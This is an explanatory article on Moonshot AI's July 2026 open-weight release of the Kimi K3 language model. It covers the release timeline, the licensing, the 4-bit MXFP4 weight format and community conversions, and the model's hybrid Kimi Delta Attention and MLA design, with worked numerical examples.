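# The release of Kimi K3: weights, license and technical report (July 27, 2026)

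## What Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026

Kimi K3 is a large language model from Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing. It answers questions, writes code, accepts images as well as text, and can work through long tasks with software tools. On July 27, 2026, Moonshot released the whole model for anyone to download, along with a technical report on how its engineers built it and some of the software they used in training. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. That made it the largest downloadable model to date, ahead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, according to Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026). Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* reported at the launch that DeepSeek's model and Meituan's LongCat-2.0 each had 1.6 trillion.

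Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, friends from Tsinghua University, founded Moonshot in March 2023. The company has about 300 employees, and its main investors include Alibaba and Tencent. Its first product was a chatbot, Kimi, named after Yang's English nickname. Before K3, Moonshot gave away Kimi K2 in July 2025 and then several updates to it. American firms adopted these models. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used Kimi to help build its own coding model, and the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi for simpler work, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, put Moonshot's annualized revenue at $300 million in June and its valuation at over $30 billion. By October the valuation was $50 billion, with a Hong Kong listing planned for early 2027, according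 to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026).

### What a model consists of

A language model is a very long calculation. The computer converts text into numbers, combines them with numbers stored in the model, called parameters, and produces a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training starts with more or less random parameters and adjusts them, over trillions of pieces of text, until the predictions are good. People in the field mostly say "parameters" when they count these numbers and "weights" when they mean the numbers themselves, stored in a file. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program that applies them in the right order can run the model without relying on its maker.

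The pieces of text are called tokens and are often parts of words. K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens. Companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. Moonshot's launch price for K3 was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with a discount for input that its servers had recently processed. The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account at once. K3's is 1,048,576 tokens, usually rounded to a million. It can hold a whole code repository or a shelf of books.

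Attention is the part of the calculation that connects a token with the tokens before it. When the model processes "it" in a sentence, attention brings in information from the noun some words earlier. Ordinary attention compares each token with every previous one, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. To avoid redoing work at each new token, the software keeps a record of the earlier ones in memory, called the KV cache ("key-value cache"), which grows with the text. At a million tokens, ordinary attention needs a great deal of computing and memory. To reduce both, Moonshot replaced about three quarters of K3's attention layers with its own variant, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which keeps a memory of fixed size.

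K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Much of such a model consists of small networks called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. About 104 billion parameters, called the active parameters, take part in processing each token. Reports on these models always give both the total and active parameter counts. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, because any expert may be needed for the next token, while the active count is a better guide to how much computing each token requires.

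These terms are enough to compare K3 with the original Kimi K2, which Moonshot released a year earlier. The exact K3 sizes come from *Kimi K3*, Diogenes's study notes on the technical report. K2's total size and expert counts come from jianyuh's *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), and its number of layers (the successive stages of the calculation) comes from AgentWiki's *Moonshot Kimi K2*.

| | Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
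|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.78 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104.2 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 93 |
| Experts used per token | 8 of 384 | 16 of 896 |
| Context window | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |

Active parameters grew slightly faster than total parameters from K2 to K3. Judging by the active count, K3 needs a little over three times as much computing per token. The increase in context was smaller for users in July than the table suggests, because Moonshot had already doubled K2's window to 256,000 tokens in September 2025.

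Moonshot also claims that K3's design and training recipe are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. According to the company's Chinese statement on the release, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *Kimi K3开放日* ("Kimi K3 open day"), this means that a unit of computing power yields about 2.5 times as much intelligence when model size and the amount of training are in the best proportion. The claim applies only to training, and the table suggests that K3 costs more to run than K2.

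### Eleven days from launch to download

Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 as a hosted service. Customers could use it through Moonshot's website, apps and API (application programming interface, which lets other companies' programs send requests to the model), but no one outside the company could have a copy. In the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the company promised the full weights by July 27 and said it was working with hosting companies and open-source programmers so that their software would be ready. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an article from the days before the July 27 release, listed the number of active parameters, the training data and methods, and the license as undisclosed.

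On Sunday, July 19, Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions. According to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026), the company said that requests in the previous 48 hours had come close to the limit of its computing clusters, and that it would keep all existing capacity for current subscribers and reopen subscriptions gradually as it added more. PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute* quoted the company's English announcement: "Kimi K3 has received far more love than we expected".

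K3's page on Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish their models, showed a short description of the model and a countdown to July 27. Moonshot AI published the weights that day, as promised.

Some accounts of these events differ by a day, probably because of time zones. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) gives the announced release time for the weights as midnight UTC on July 27, which was 8 a.m. in Beijing but 8 p.m. on July 26 in New York. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that discusses K3's design, gives July 26 for the weights. Caixin and Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* date K3's launch to July 17, while hfviewer dates it to July 16. Any announcement made after noon in New York on July 16 would have fallen on July 17 in Beijing.

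Moonshot has since released a successor to K3, K3.1 Pro, with the same total and active parameter counts. As with K3, it offered the model through its API first and released the weights less than two weeks later. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that the model appeared on the API on October 23, with weights promised by November 4, and Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* confirms that the weights came out on November 4.

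### What was in the release

Moonshot's release-day statement covers the weights, the report and three pieces of software. With the page that describes the model, that makes six items:

- The weights, a download of 1.56 terabytes.
- The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, which is the page that accompanies the weights, with specifications, test results and instructions for use.
- The technical report, the Kimi Team's *Kimi K3* (2026), 47 pages on the design, training and testing of the model.
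- MoonEP, a library that moves data between processors when the experts of one model are spread over many of them.
- AgentENV, a system for running very large numbers of isolated virtual computers, in which K3 practised tasks during training. Moonshot developed it with KVCache.ai.
- FlashKDA, a fast implementation of Kimi Delta Attention for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. This one was already public; Moonshot listed it again because K3's training depended on it.

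Diogenes lists more software than this, with six repositories, each under a standard open-source license (MIT or Apache-2.0). Two contain programs that K3 wrote, MiniTriton (a compiler for GPU code) and nano-kpu. Moonshot labels both as demonstrations.

Moonshot's list does not include the training data. The release fully answered two questions left open at launch, the active parameter count and the license, but on training it covered only the method. An outside laboratory can study how Moonshot trained K3 and reuse several of the tools, but it would have to assemble its own text, images and practice tasks before trying to repeat the work.

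### Open weights, API access and open source

With API access, the model stays on the provider's machines, and the customer sends text and gets text back. The provider sees what the customer sends, sets the price, and can change or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on hardware they choose, keep their data in house, and train the model further for a special purpose. Moonshot cannot switch that copy off or replace it with a newer version. It also cannot see how the copy is used, which matters for misuse as much as for privacy.

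In practice, few organizations have computers that can hold 1.56 terabytes of weights in working memory, so for most people the release means a choice of hosts. Willison (2026) observed in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that on the day the weights came out, seven companies were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and most charged the same prices as Moonshot. The open weights therefore gave customers somewhere else to go if Moonshot had no room for them, but did not immediately make K3 cheaper.

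Open source is a stricter term. Open-source software comes with its source code, the form in which programmers write and change it, under a license that lets anyone use it for any purpose, including commercial ones. K3's license doesn't meet this standard, because it requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot first. Whether the weights count as source code depends on the definition. They can be modified through further training, but they are the product of a training run, and the closest equivalent to source code would be the data and the full training program.

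Many news reports called K3 open source anyway. Caixin did so when covering the launch, before there was anything to download. Moonshot has been more careful, and Willison credits it for consistently writing "open weight". In the Chinese statement, Moonshot likewise "publishes" (发布) the weights but "open-sources" (开源) the three tools.

### Why give the weights away?

Training K3 was expensive, and Moonshot could have continued to sell it only as a service, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. In its release-day statement, the company said that open weights lower the barrier to using AI, encourage innovation, and give users more control over their data. It added that a technology as consequential as artificial general intelligence is best developed in a broad, open ecosystem. The shorter explanation in the abstract of the Kimi Team's report is that releasing the weights helps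 research and speeds up adoption.

The report also contains an argument about the state of open models, which explains K3's size better than it explains the decision to publish. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* summarizes the argument. Developers can improve a model by spending more computing power before release, on a larger model and more data, or afterwards, on longer reasoning and practice at tasks. The report counts reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) as part of the second approach. Open-model developers had made fast progress with that approach, but most of their models had stayed at around one trillion parameters. The Kimi Team argued that if they all kept refining models of similar size, their results would converge and the best closed models would pull further ahead, so somebody had to train a much larger open model.

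Scientific American gives a more commercial explanation, which is that opening a model lets its maker benefit from other companies' computing power. Moonshot is short of computing power, partly because US export controls keep the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. Fortune quoted its president, Yutong Zhang, as saying earlier in 2026, "We knew we didn’t have the luxury to simply scale up compute." With limited computing power, Moonshot can't serve everyone who wants its model. If other companies host K3 on their own chips, the model still spreads, programmers build products around it, and the license gives Moonshot a basis for negotiating with the larger hosts.

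The events of July fit this reading well but don't prove it. Moonshot had to turn new subscribers away while it was the only seller. But it had already promised on July 16, three days before it paused new subscriptions, to release the weights, so that week's shortage cannot have caused the decision. It had also released K2 a year earlier under a license that required the largest commercial users only to display the model's name, which suggests that Moonshot valued wide adoption even when hosts paid it nothing. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can believe in open models and also need other people's GPUs.

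Other companies had their own reasons to want such releases. On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an open letter from 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM, which asked the US Congress not to restrict open models prematurely. Nvidia has a clear interest in open models, since many of their hosts run them on its chips. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* mentions the letter alongside the release of K3 that same week. In its release-day statement, Moonshot welcomed the support it had heard in the preceding weeks from the AI community and from unnamed "technology leaders" who shared its vision.

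## The weight files and the MXFP4 format

K3's repository on Hugging Face contains 118 files totaling 1.56 terabytes (TB). Nearly all of that is in 96 numbered weight files in the safetensors format, which holds plain arrays of numbers and no program code. The other files include the license, the model card, a configuration file with the model's dimensions, and Python programs that build the model and prepare its input.

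Judging by the file sizes, most of the weight files hold one layer each. The first is 2.34 gigabytes (GB), which is consistent with it holding K3's single layer without experts. The files after it are about 17 GB, except every fourth one, which is 16.6 GB. Every fourth layer of K3 uses full attention, which takes fewer weights than KDA.

The Python code did not quite match the weights. According to Patronus AI's *Kimi-K3-NVFP4*, a converted copy of the model, the code for each KDA layer is written for 96 numbers, one per attention head, that control how fast the layer's memory fades. The weight files contain 128, so the standard loading command fails. Patronus AI checked all 69 KDA layers, found that the last 32 numbers were always zero, and included a fix with its copy.

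### How MXFP4 stores a weight

Developers usually train models with 16-bit weights, most often in the BF16 format. K3's weights would fill about 5.6 TB at 16 bits each. Moonshot instead stored most of them in MXFP4, an industry-standard format with 4 bits per weight.

In MXFP4, the first bit of each 4-bit number gives its sign. The next two bits select one of four pairs of values: 0 and 0.5, 1 and 1.5, 2 and 3, or 4 and 6. The last bit selects one value from the pair. The gap between neighboring values grows from 0.5 near zero to 2 between 4 and 6.

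Most weights in a trained model are much smaller than 1, so the 4-bit values need a scale. MXFP4 divides the weights into blocks of 32 and gives each block one 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two. A block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight.

A miniature K3 that programmers use for debugging, tiny-random's *kimi-k3*, comes with code for the whole conversion. The code first finds the largest weight in a block and divides it by 6, the largest 4-bit value. Suppose the largest weight is 0.09. The result is 0.015, and the nearest power of two is 1/64, which becomes the scale. The code then divides each weight by the scale and rounds to the nearest available value. Here are five weights from such a block:

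| Original weight | Divided by 1/64 | Nearest 4-bit value | Weight after rounding | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0.0938 | +0.0038 |
| 0.076 | 4.86 | 4 | 0.0625 | −0.0135 |
| 0.041 | 2.62 | 3 | 0.0469 | +0.0059 |
| −0.020 | −1.28 | −1.5 | −0.0234 | −0.0034 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 | −0.0030 |

The second weight loses 18% of its size because it falls in the wide gap between 4 and 6, and the smallest weight rounds to zero. The largest weight in a block can also lose accuracy. If it were 0.12, this method would still choose a scale of 1/64, and dividing by that scale would give 7.68. The format's largest value is 6, so the stored weight would be 22% too small. Errors like these partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products.

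### Training with the rounding in place

Quantization means storing a model's numbers at lower precision. The simplest method is to round them after training, but then training cannot compensate for the rounding errors. An earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, gives an idea of how much accuracy this can lose. Its weights were already 4-bit, in a different format. *Kimi K2.6 MXFP4* is a copy that someone converted by plain rounding, with both weights and intermediate results in 4 bits. It scored 89.05% on MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, against 89.62% for the original.

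Quantization-aware training rounds the weights during training. The software typically keeps a precise copy of every weight but uses the rounded value whenever it runs the model. It then works out how the weights should change to improve the output and applies those changes to the precise copies.

A tiny change to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the output doesn't change and can't be used to work out whether to raise or lower the weight. The usual solution is to calculate the adjustment as if the rounding step weren't there. Small adjustments then build up in the precise copy until the weight crosses a rounding boundary. In the table above, 0.076 would have to grow to just over 0.078 before its 4-bit value jumped from 4 to 6. When training ends, the developer can discard the precise copies.

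According to Moonshot's model card, K3's quantization-aware training began with supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learns from example answers, and continued through the rest of training. Pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, therefore ran without the simulated 4-bit rounding, but every later stage included it. The 4-bit files are the finished model, not a compressed copy made afterwards.

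Moonshot also trained K3 with activations in MXFP8. Activations are the intermediate results that the model computes for each token as it passes through the layers. Like MXFP4, MXFP8 has one scale per block of 32 numbers, but it uses 8 bits for each number. The model card gives "broad hardware compatibility" as the reason for combining these formats. Someone who runs K3 can still use more precise activations. For example, Patronus AI's setup keeps the weights at 4 bits in memory but does the arithmetic at 16 bits.

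The model card has no test results for a higher-precision K3, so it doesn't show how much the 4-bit format reduced quality, if at all. Outsiders can't measure this themselves, because Moonshot released the weights only in MXFP4. They can convert the files to 16 bits, but that only makes the files larger, because, as Patronus AI points out, a finer format cannot restore information that rounding has removed.

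Moonshot also did not release a base model, meaning the model after pre-training but before fine-tuning. Researchers use base models to study what later training changes, and some companies prefer to start their own training from one. Anyone who wants to train K3 further has to start from Moonshot's fine-tuned model.

### Why reports of the size differ

Some accounts give K3's size as 1.4 TB and others as 1.56 TB. The lower figure is a quick estimate based on 2.8 trillion weights at half a byte each. It leaves out the scales and assumes that every weight is stored in 4 bits.

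The configuration file seems to support the assumption, because it applies MXFP4 to every linear layer, meaning every part of the model that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. But tiny-random, which made a test model, found that only the routed experts, the 896 in each layer that K3 chooses among, are in MXFP4 in the weight files. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, another conversion, confirms this with a full inventory. Of the 249,694 arrays of weights in the release, 247,296 are in 4 bits, all in routed experts. Attention, the image encoder and the two shared experts that process every token in each expert layer are not in 4 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model, says that everything outside the routed experts is in BF16, although tiny-random's code keeps a few small arrays at 32 bits to match the original.

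K3 has 92 layers with 896 experts each, and each expert consists of three matrices of 3,584 × 3,072 weights. That makes 92 × 896 × 3 = 247,296 matrices, the same number as in VESSL's inventory. Together they contain 2.72 trillion weights, which leaves about 57 billion for the rest of the model.

| Part of the model | Weights | Bits per weight | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 billion | 4.25 | 1.45 TB |
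| Everything else | about 57 billion | 16 | 0.11 TB |
| Total | 2,780 billion | | 1.56 TB |

Patronus AI's count agrees exactly. Its software processed 85,085,650,944 blocks of 32 weights each, which gives the total of 2.72 trillion expert weights. The parts outside the routed experts have 2% of the weights but take up 7% of the space.

Units add to the confusion. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, but many programs count in tebibytes (TiB), which are about 10% larger, and some label them "TB" anyway. K3 needs 1.56 trillion bytes of disk space, which is 1.56 TB or 1.42 TiB. A figure of 1.4 can therefore come from either the rough estimate or a correct measurement in tebibytes.

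### Other 4-bit versions

Other companies and volunteers soon published their own conversions of K3. Some are about as large as the original and are meant for particular chips or software. NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, has the same 16 patterns as MXFP4, but it uses smaller blocks of 16 weights, and its scales can be powers of two or values between them. Patronus AI could therefore convert every block of K3 to NVFP4 without changing any weights. GrEarl, who made a similar lossless version, reports in *Kimi-K3 NVFP4A16* that the extra scales make the files 5.45% larger.

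Because the weights are identical, Patronus AI's test results give an idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, 16 runs scored between 90.9% and 96.0%, with an average of 92.96%, close to the 93.5% that Moonshot published. The limit on output length mattered much more. In one run with a limit of 16,384 tokens, K3 scored 87.4% because it ran out of tokens before answering about a tenth of the questions. With a limit of 65,536 tokens, it scored 96.0%.

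In its own version of August 14, NVIDIA (2026) also reduced most of the attention weights to 8 bits. It tested this version and the original under the same conditions, which makes the comparison more reliable than one with published scores. On six benchmarks covering science, coding, tool use, images and long documents, the converted model scored slightly higher on three and slightly lower on the other three. The largest difference was 0.8 percentage points, on a test with simulated telephone-company customers. K3 therefore seems to perform about as well with 8-bit attention weights, even though those weights did not go through 4-bit training.

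VESSL replaced MXFP4 with 4-bit integers in blocks of 128 and got 18% more output from the same 16 GPUs. The converted model's scores on four benchmarks were within the expected random variation of Moonshot's published scores, but this is weaker evidence than Nvidia's because VESSL's test setup differed from Moonshot's. On one long-document test, the converted model scored 7.3 points higher than the original, but VESSL warns against treating that as an improvement.

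### Much smaller versions

Other conversions aim to fit K3 on fewer or cheaper machines. Most of them use GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program that can run models on ordinary processors as well as GPUs. Their makers usually report two measures. Top-1 agreement is how often the smaller version and a reference version rank the same next token first. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a sample text: 1 would be perfect, and 2 corresponds to guessing between two equally likely tokens each time. Unsloth, which makes software for running and training models, reports these results:

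| Unsloth version | Size | Top-1 agreement | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lossless | 1,560 GB | reference | 1.46 |
| 2-bit, largest | 861 GB | 90.4% | 1.74 |
| 2-bit, smallest | 711 GB | 84.1% | 2.13 |
| 1-bit, larger | 649 GB | 81.2% | 2.36 |
| 1-bit, smaller | 594 GB | 78.9% | 2.58 |

The smallest version thus ranks a different token first than the original does about once in every five tokens. Many of these differences will be harmless, such as a synonym, but a long programming task has thousands of chances for one that matters. Unsloth calls this version "surprisingly usable". AtomicChat's *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports nearly the same agreement, 78.7%, for its own 590 GB version. AtomicChat's largest file is 2,955 GB, almost twice the size of the original, because it stores the 4-bit weights in an 8-bit format. It contains no more information than Moonshot's files, and serves as a reference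 and as a source for the smaller versions.

Perplexity figures from different publishers are not comparable, since each uses its own sample text. qtum's *Kimi K3 GGUF* reports a perplexity of 1.88 for Unsloth's 594 GB version, which Unsloth had measured at 2.58. In qtum's test, the lossless version scored 1.35.

The "1-bit" label is also inexact, since the format qtum used for the experts takes about 1.56 bits per weight. qtum found that to be the practical minimum. A 1.125-bit format, which keeps little more than the sign of each weight, raised perplexity to about 500,000 and made the model useless.

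To get below 512 GiB, a common amount of memory in large computers, qtum removed the 64 experts that contributed least from the 896 in each layer. K3 uses its experts very unevenly. On qtum's sample of code, English and Chinese, the busiest expert in one layer processed 57,948 tokens and the least busy 52. The removal reduced the size from 540 to 503 GiB and raised perplexity from 1.92 to 1.96, a difference within the margin of error. But the test covered only about 6,000 tokens of English Wikipedia text, and the sample used to choose the experts included text from the same collection. A rarely used expert may matter for a language or subject that neither the test nor the sample covered.

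QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a middle option, averaging 2.5 bits per expert weight and taking up 899 GiB. By QuantTrio's measurements, the new weights typically differ from Moonshot's by about 4% of the typical weight at 4 bits, 18% at 3 bits and 45% at 2 bits. QuantTrio used 2 bits for nearly two thirds of the expert layers. It has no benchmark results for this version and advises users to test it on their own work first.

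## How the model handles a million tokens: attention and depth

In an ordinary attention layer, the model turns every token into three vectors (lists of numbers) called a query, a key and a value. For each new token, it compares the token's query with the keys of all tokens so far. It then adds up those tokens' values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. Each of K3's attention layers has 96 heads that do this in parallel, each with its own vectors of 128 numbers.

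Reading a full context window of 1,048,576 tokens this way takes about 550 billion comparisons per head. Stored as 16-bit numbers, the keys and values of one token take up 96 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 49,152 bytes in each layer. For 93 layers and a full window, the cache for a single request takes up 4.8 TB, about three times the size of K3's weights.

K3 avoids most of the growth in memory use on long inputs by using Kimi Delta Attention, which has a fixed-size memory, in 69 of its layers. The other 24 layers still store data for every token, but in compressed form.

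### Linear attention

KDA is a kind of linear attention, which weights earlier tokens differently from ordinary attention. Both start with the dot product of the query and key vectors, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Ordinary attention then applies softmax, which exponentiates each dot product and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the weights add up to 1. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the dot product itself as the weight.

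*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that a layer without softmax doesn't need a cache. With softmax, the weight of an old token depends on the new query in a way that the layer can't compute in advance, so it has to keep every key and value. Without softmax, the output is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens i, and the layer can get exactly the same sum by doing the multiplications in a different order. It first multiplies each key by its value, which gives a 128 × 128 table of numbers, and adds that table to a running total. When a query arrives, the layer multiplies it by the total to get the output.

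The running total is the layer's state, S, and each head has its own. Processing a token near the end of a million-token text takes no more work than processing the tenth token, and the state still contains 16,384 numbers.

But these numbers are sums, and the layer can't separate them into their parts. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, an explanation by the developers of a program for running large models, gives the example of a text that says a man is in Beijing and later that he has moved to Shanghai. If both sentences produce the same key, the state contains both cities, and the layer reads out a blend. Keys that are merely similar also interfere. When two keys of length 1 are at an angle of 60 degrees, reading out either value also adds half of the other.

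### Correcting and forgetting

The delta rule updates stored information that has changed, such as a man's address after he moves. Before writing, the layer looks up the value that its state currently returns for the new key. It then writes only the difference between the new value and the old one, scaled by β, a number between 0 and 1. When β is 1, the new value fully replaces the old one, and when it is 0, nothing changes. DeltaNet, an earlier design, works this way.

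The delta rule corrects old content only when a similar key comes up again. Everything else stays in the state and keeps interfering. Gated DeltaNet therefore adds a forget gate, a number α between 0 and 1 that multiplies the whole state at every token, so all old content fades at the same rate.

KDA's own contribution is to use 128 forget rates per head, one for each entry of the key. Each entry, or channel, corresponds to one row of the state. A row with a rate near 1 can hold its contents for a long time, while a row with a rate of 0.5 is nearly empty after five or six tokens. The model calculates new rates for every token. (K3 also limits how much a row can lose in one step, which makes KDA faster to compute.)

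The complete update is:

Sₜ = (I − β k kᵀ) Diag(α) Sₜ₋₁ + β k vᵀ

- Sₜ₋₁ is the state before the token, and Sₜ the state after it.
- k and v are the token's key and value, as columns of numbers. The layer scales k to length 1.
- The small T turns a column into a row, so k vᵀ is the table of products described above.
- Diag(α) is a matrix with the forget rates on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by it scales each row of the state by that row's rate.
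- I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. Subtracting β k kᵀ from it removes a fraction β of what the faded state returns for k.

The layer first fades the state, then erases some of the old value and writes the new one. It then outputs Sₜᵀq, where q is the token's query.

Here is an example of one step for a tiny head with two channels and a 2 × 2 state. The forget rates are 0.8 and 0.5, the key is (0.6, 0.8), the value is (2, 6) and β is 0.5.

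| | First row of S | Second row of S | What S returns for the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the token | 5, 0 | 4, 10 | 6.2, 8 |
| After fading | 4, 0 | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| After erasing and writing | 3.4, 0.6 | 1.2, 5.8 | 3, 5 |

The state's output for the key is 0.6 times the first row plus 0.8 times the second. After fading, this is (4, 4). The new value minus this output is (−2, 2). Because β is 0.5, the layer takes half of that difference, (−1, 1), and adds 0.6 times it to the first row and 0.8 times it to the second. The state then returns (3, 5) for the key, halfway between the old value and the new one.

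The write doesn't change what is stored under a key perpendicular to the one in the example. For one such key, (0.8, −0.6), the faded state returns (2, −3) both before and after the write. Fading is less selective because it affects every key that uses the row.

*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a comparison of such designs, points out that KDA still has a single β per head for each token. Within a head, KDA can forget in some channels and remember in others, but it has to correct all of them with the same strength.

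### Why 24 layers keep full attention

A head with 128 channels can hold at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. If a text produces more, some keys must overlap, and their values mix. The delta rule and the forget gates help the layer use its limited capacity well, but don't increase it.

Forgetting also adds up over a long text. To keep half of its contents across K3's whole context window, a row would have to retain an average of about 99.99993% of them at each token. KDA is good at keeping track of what a text is about and what has changed recently, but by the end of a very long contract it may have lost a reference number from the third page. Full attention keeps a separate entry for every token, so it can still find the number.

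K3 repeats a pattern of three KDA layers and one full-attention layer 23 times, then ends with one more full-attention layer. In total, it has 69 KDA layers and 24 full-attention layers.

The full-attention layers use Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA), which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model. An MLA layer stores one shared, compressed vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values for all 96 heads from it, whereas ordinary attention stores a key and a value for each head. In K3, this vector and a small extra part total 576 numbers, or 1,152 bytes at 16 bits each, about 1/43 of the 49,152 bytes that ordinary attention would need.

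K3's version is "gated" because the layer can reduce its output depending on the token. Without such a gate, a head has to distribute all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant, and many heads learn to put it on the first token, where it does little harm. This is called an attention sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), gating reduced the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in the original experiments. Those experiments stopped at 128,000 tokens. The K3 report includes benchmark scores at up to a million tokens but no measurements of sinks, so it is unknown whether the gate still works as well at that length.

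K3 also has no position encoding. Most models need one because the dot product of a query and a key doesn't depend on where the tokens are. The usual method, RoPE, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In K3 the KDA layers make this unnecessary, because content from earlier tokens has gone through more rounds of fading and correction than content from recent ones. The MLA layers get information about order indirectly, from the output of the KDA layers. Raschka knows of no earlier frontier-level model that omits position encoding from all its layers.

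This makes it easier to lengthen the context window during training. With RoPE, developers usually have to adjust the angles when they move to longer texts. In *Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper about another part of K3's design, Moonshot's Kimi Team extended the context window of a smaller model with the same mix of layers from 4,096 to 32,000 tokens without any such adjustment.

### How much memory the hybrid saves

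Moonshot's earlier K2 used full attention in every layer. If K3 did the same, with MLA in all 93 layers, it would store 93 × 1,152 = 107,136 bytes per token. K3 has only 24 MLA layers, so it stores 24 × 1,152 = 27,648 bytes.

K3 also stores the KDA states, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. One layer has 96 heads with 128 × 128 numbers each, which take up 3 MiB at 16 bits per number. Three small buffers, which hold the last few tokens' data for a preparatory step, add 216 KiB per layer. The total for 69 layers is 222 MiB, or 232 million bytes, for every request the server is working on.

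The table compares the two designs with ordinary attention at several lengths:

| Tokens | K3 (69 KDA, 24 MLA) | 93 MLA layers | 93 ordinary layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 GB | 0.11 GB | 4.6 GB |
| 2,923 | 0.31 GB | 0.31 GB | 13.4 GB |
| 100,000 | 3.0 GB | 10.7 GB | 457 GB |
| 1,048,576 | 29.2 GB | 112.3 GB | 4,793 GB |

Below about 2,923 tokens, K3 uses more memory than the all-MLA design would. At that length, the compressed entries in one MLA layer take up as much space as the state of one KDA layer. Short chatbot questions are often below it, but they use little memory in either design. For very long texts, the saving approaches but can't exceed a factor of 93/24, or just under 3.9, because the memory used by the 24 MLA layers keeps growing with the text. Most of the reduction from 4.8 TB comes from MLA's compression, which K2 already had.

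The break-even point depends on the precision at which the software stores the KDA states. Some programs use 32 bits to limit rounding errors, which raises the fixed amount to 429 MiB and the break-even point to about 5,650 tokens. SGLang's figure of about 54 MB on each of eight GPUs is consistent with 32-bit storage. Its figure of about 105 GB for an all-MLA cache at a million tokens is the same amount as the table's 112 GB, counted in binary units.

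KDA's fixed-size state makes it harder to reuse work across requests. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, a server can normally process that text once and reuse the cache. But KDA overwrites its state with every token, so the server can only resume from points where it saved a copy.

The hybrid design reduces computation as well as memory use, but computation still grows faster than the number of tokens, because each of the 24 MLA layers compares every token with all the earlier ones.

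### Kimi Linear, the small-scale trial

Moonshot tested this combination in October 2025 on Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. It first compared KDA with related mechanisms on three artificial tasks: reproducing a palindrome, recalling the value paired with one of many keys, and keeping track of a stack (a list whose newest item is always removed first). All three require a model to drop stored items at the right moment.

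KDA matched or beat Gated DeltaNet at every length from 256 to 2,048 tokens. On the first two tasks, it reached full accuracy in about a third of the training steps. Mamba2, which fades its state but has no delta rule, scored zero on all three tasks by 1,024 tokens.

*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) mainly compares the 48-billion-parameter hybrid with an all-MLA version trained with the same recipe. It reports that the hybrid did better on every task evaluated, with up to 75% less cache and up to six times the throughput at a million tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a test of exam questions, the all-MLA version scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9 and the hybrid with KDA 51.0. On that test, most of the gain came with KDA and very little from making the model a hybrid.

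The KDA hybrid has less memory than full attention but did better on MMLU-Pro, where the questions are short enough that the limits of a fixed state hardly matter. On RULER, a more demanding set of long-text tasks, it scored 84.3 at 128,000 tokens and ran about four times as fast as full attention, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear*, the page that accompanies the code.

K3 has 58 times as many parameters as Kimi Linear, so these results can't settle how well the design works at K3's scale. A later test of K3 itself gives more direct evidence. The BrowseComp benchmark requires a model to find obscure facts on the web, which can involve reading many pages. K3 scored 91.2% in its standard run, where it condensed its notes whenever they passed 300,000 tokens. It scored 90.4% in a second run, where Moonshot turned this off and let the text grow to the full million tokens. The longer context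 evidently did not hurt performance much. But the result depends on the MLA layers as well as on KDA, and a browsing task doesn't necessarily require exact recall of something read 900,000 tokens earlier.

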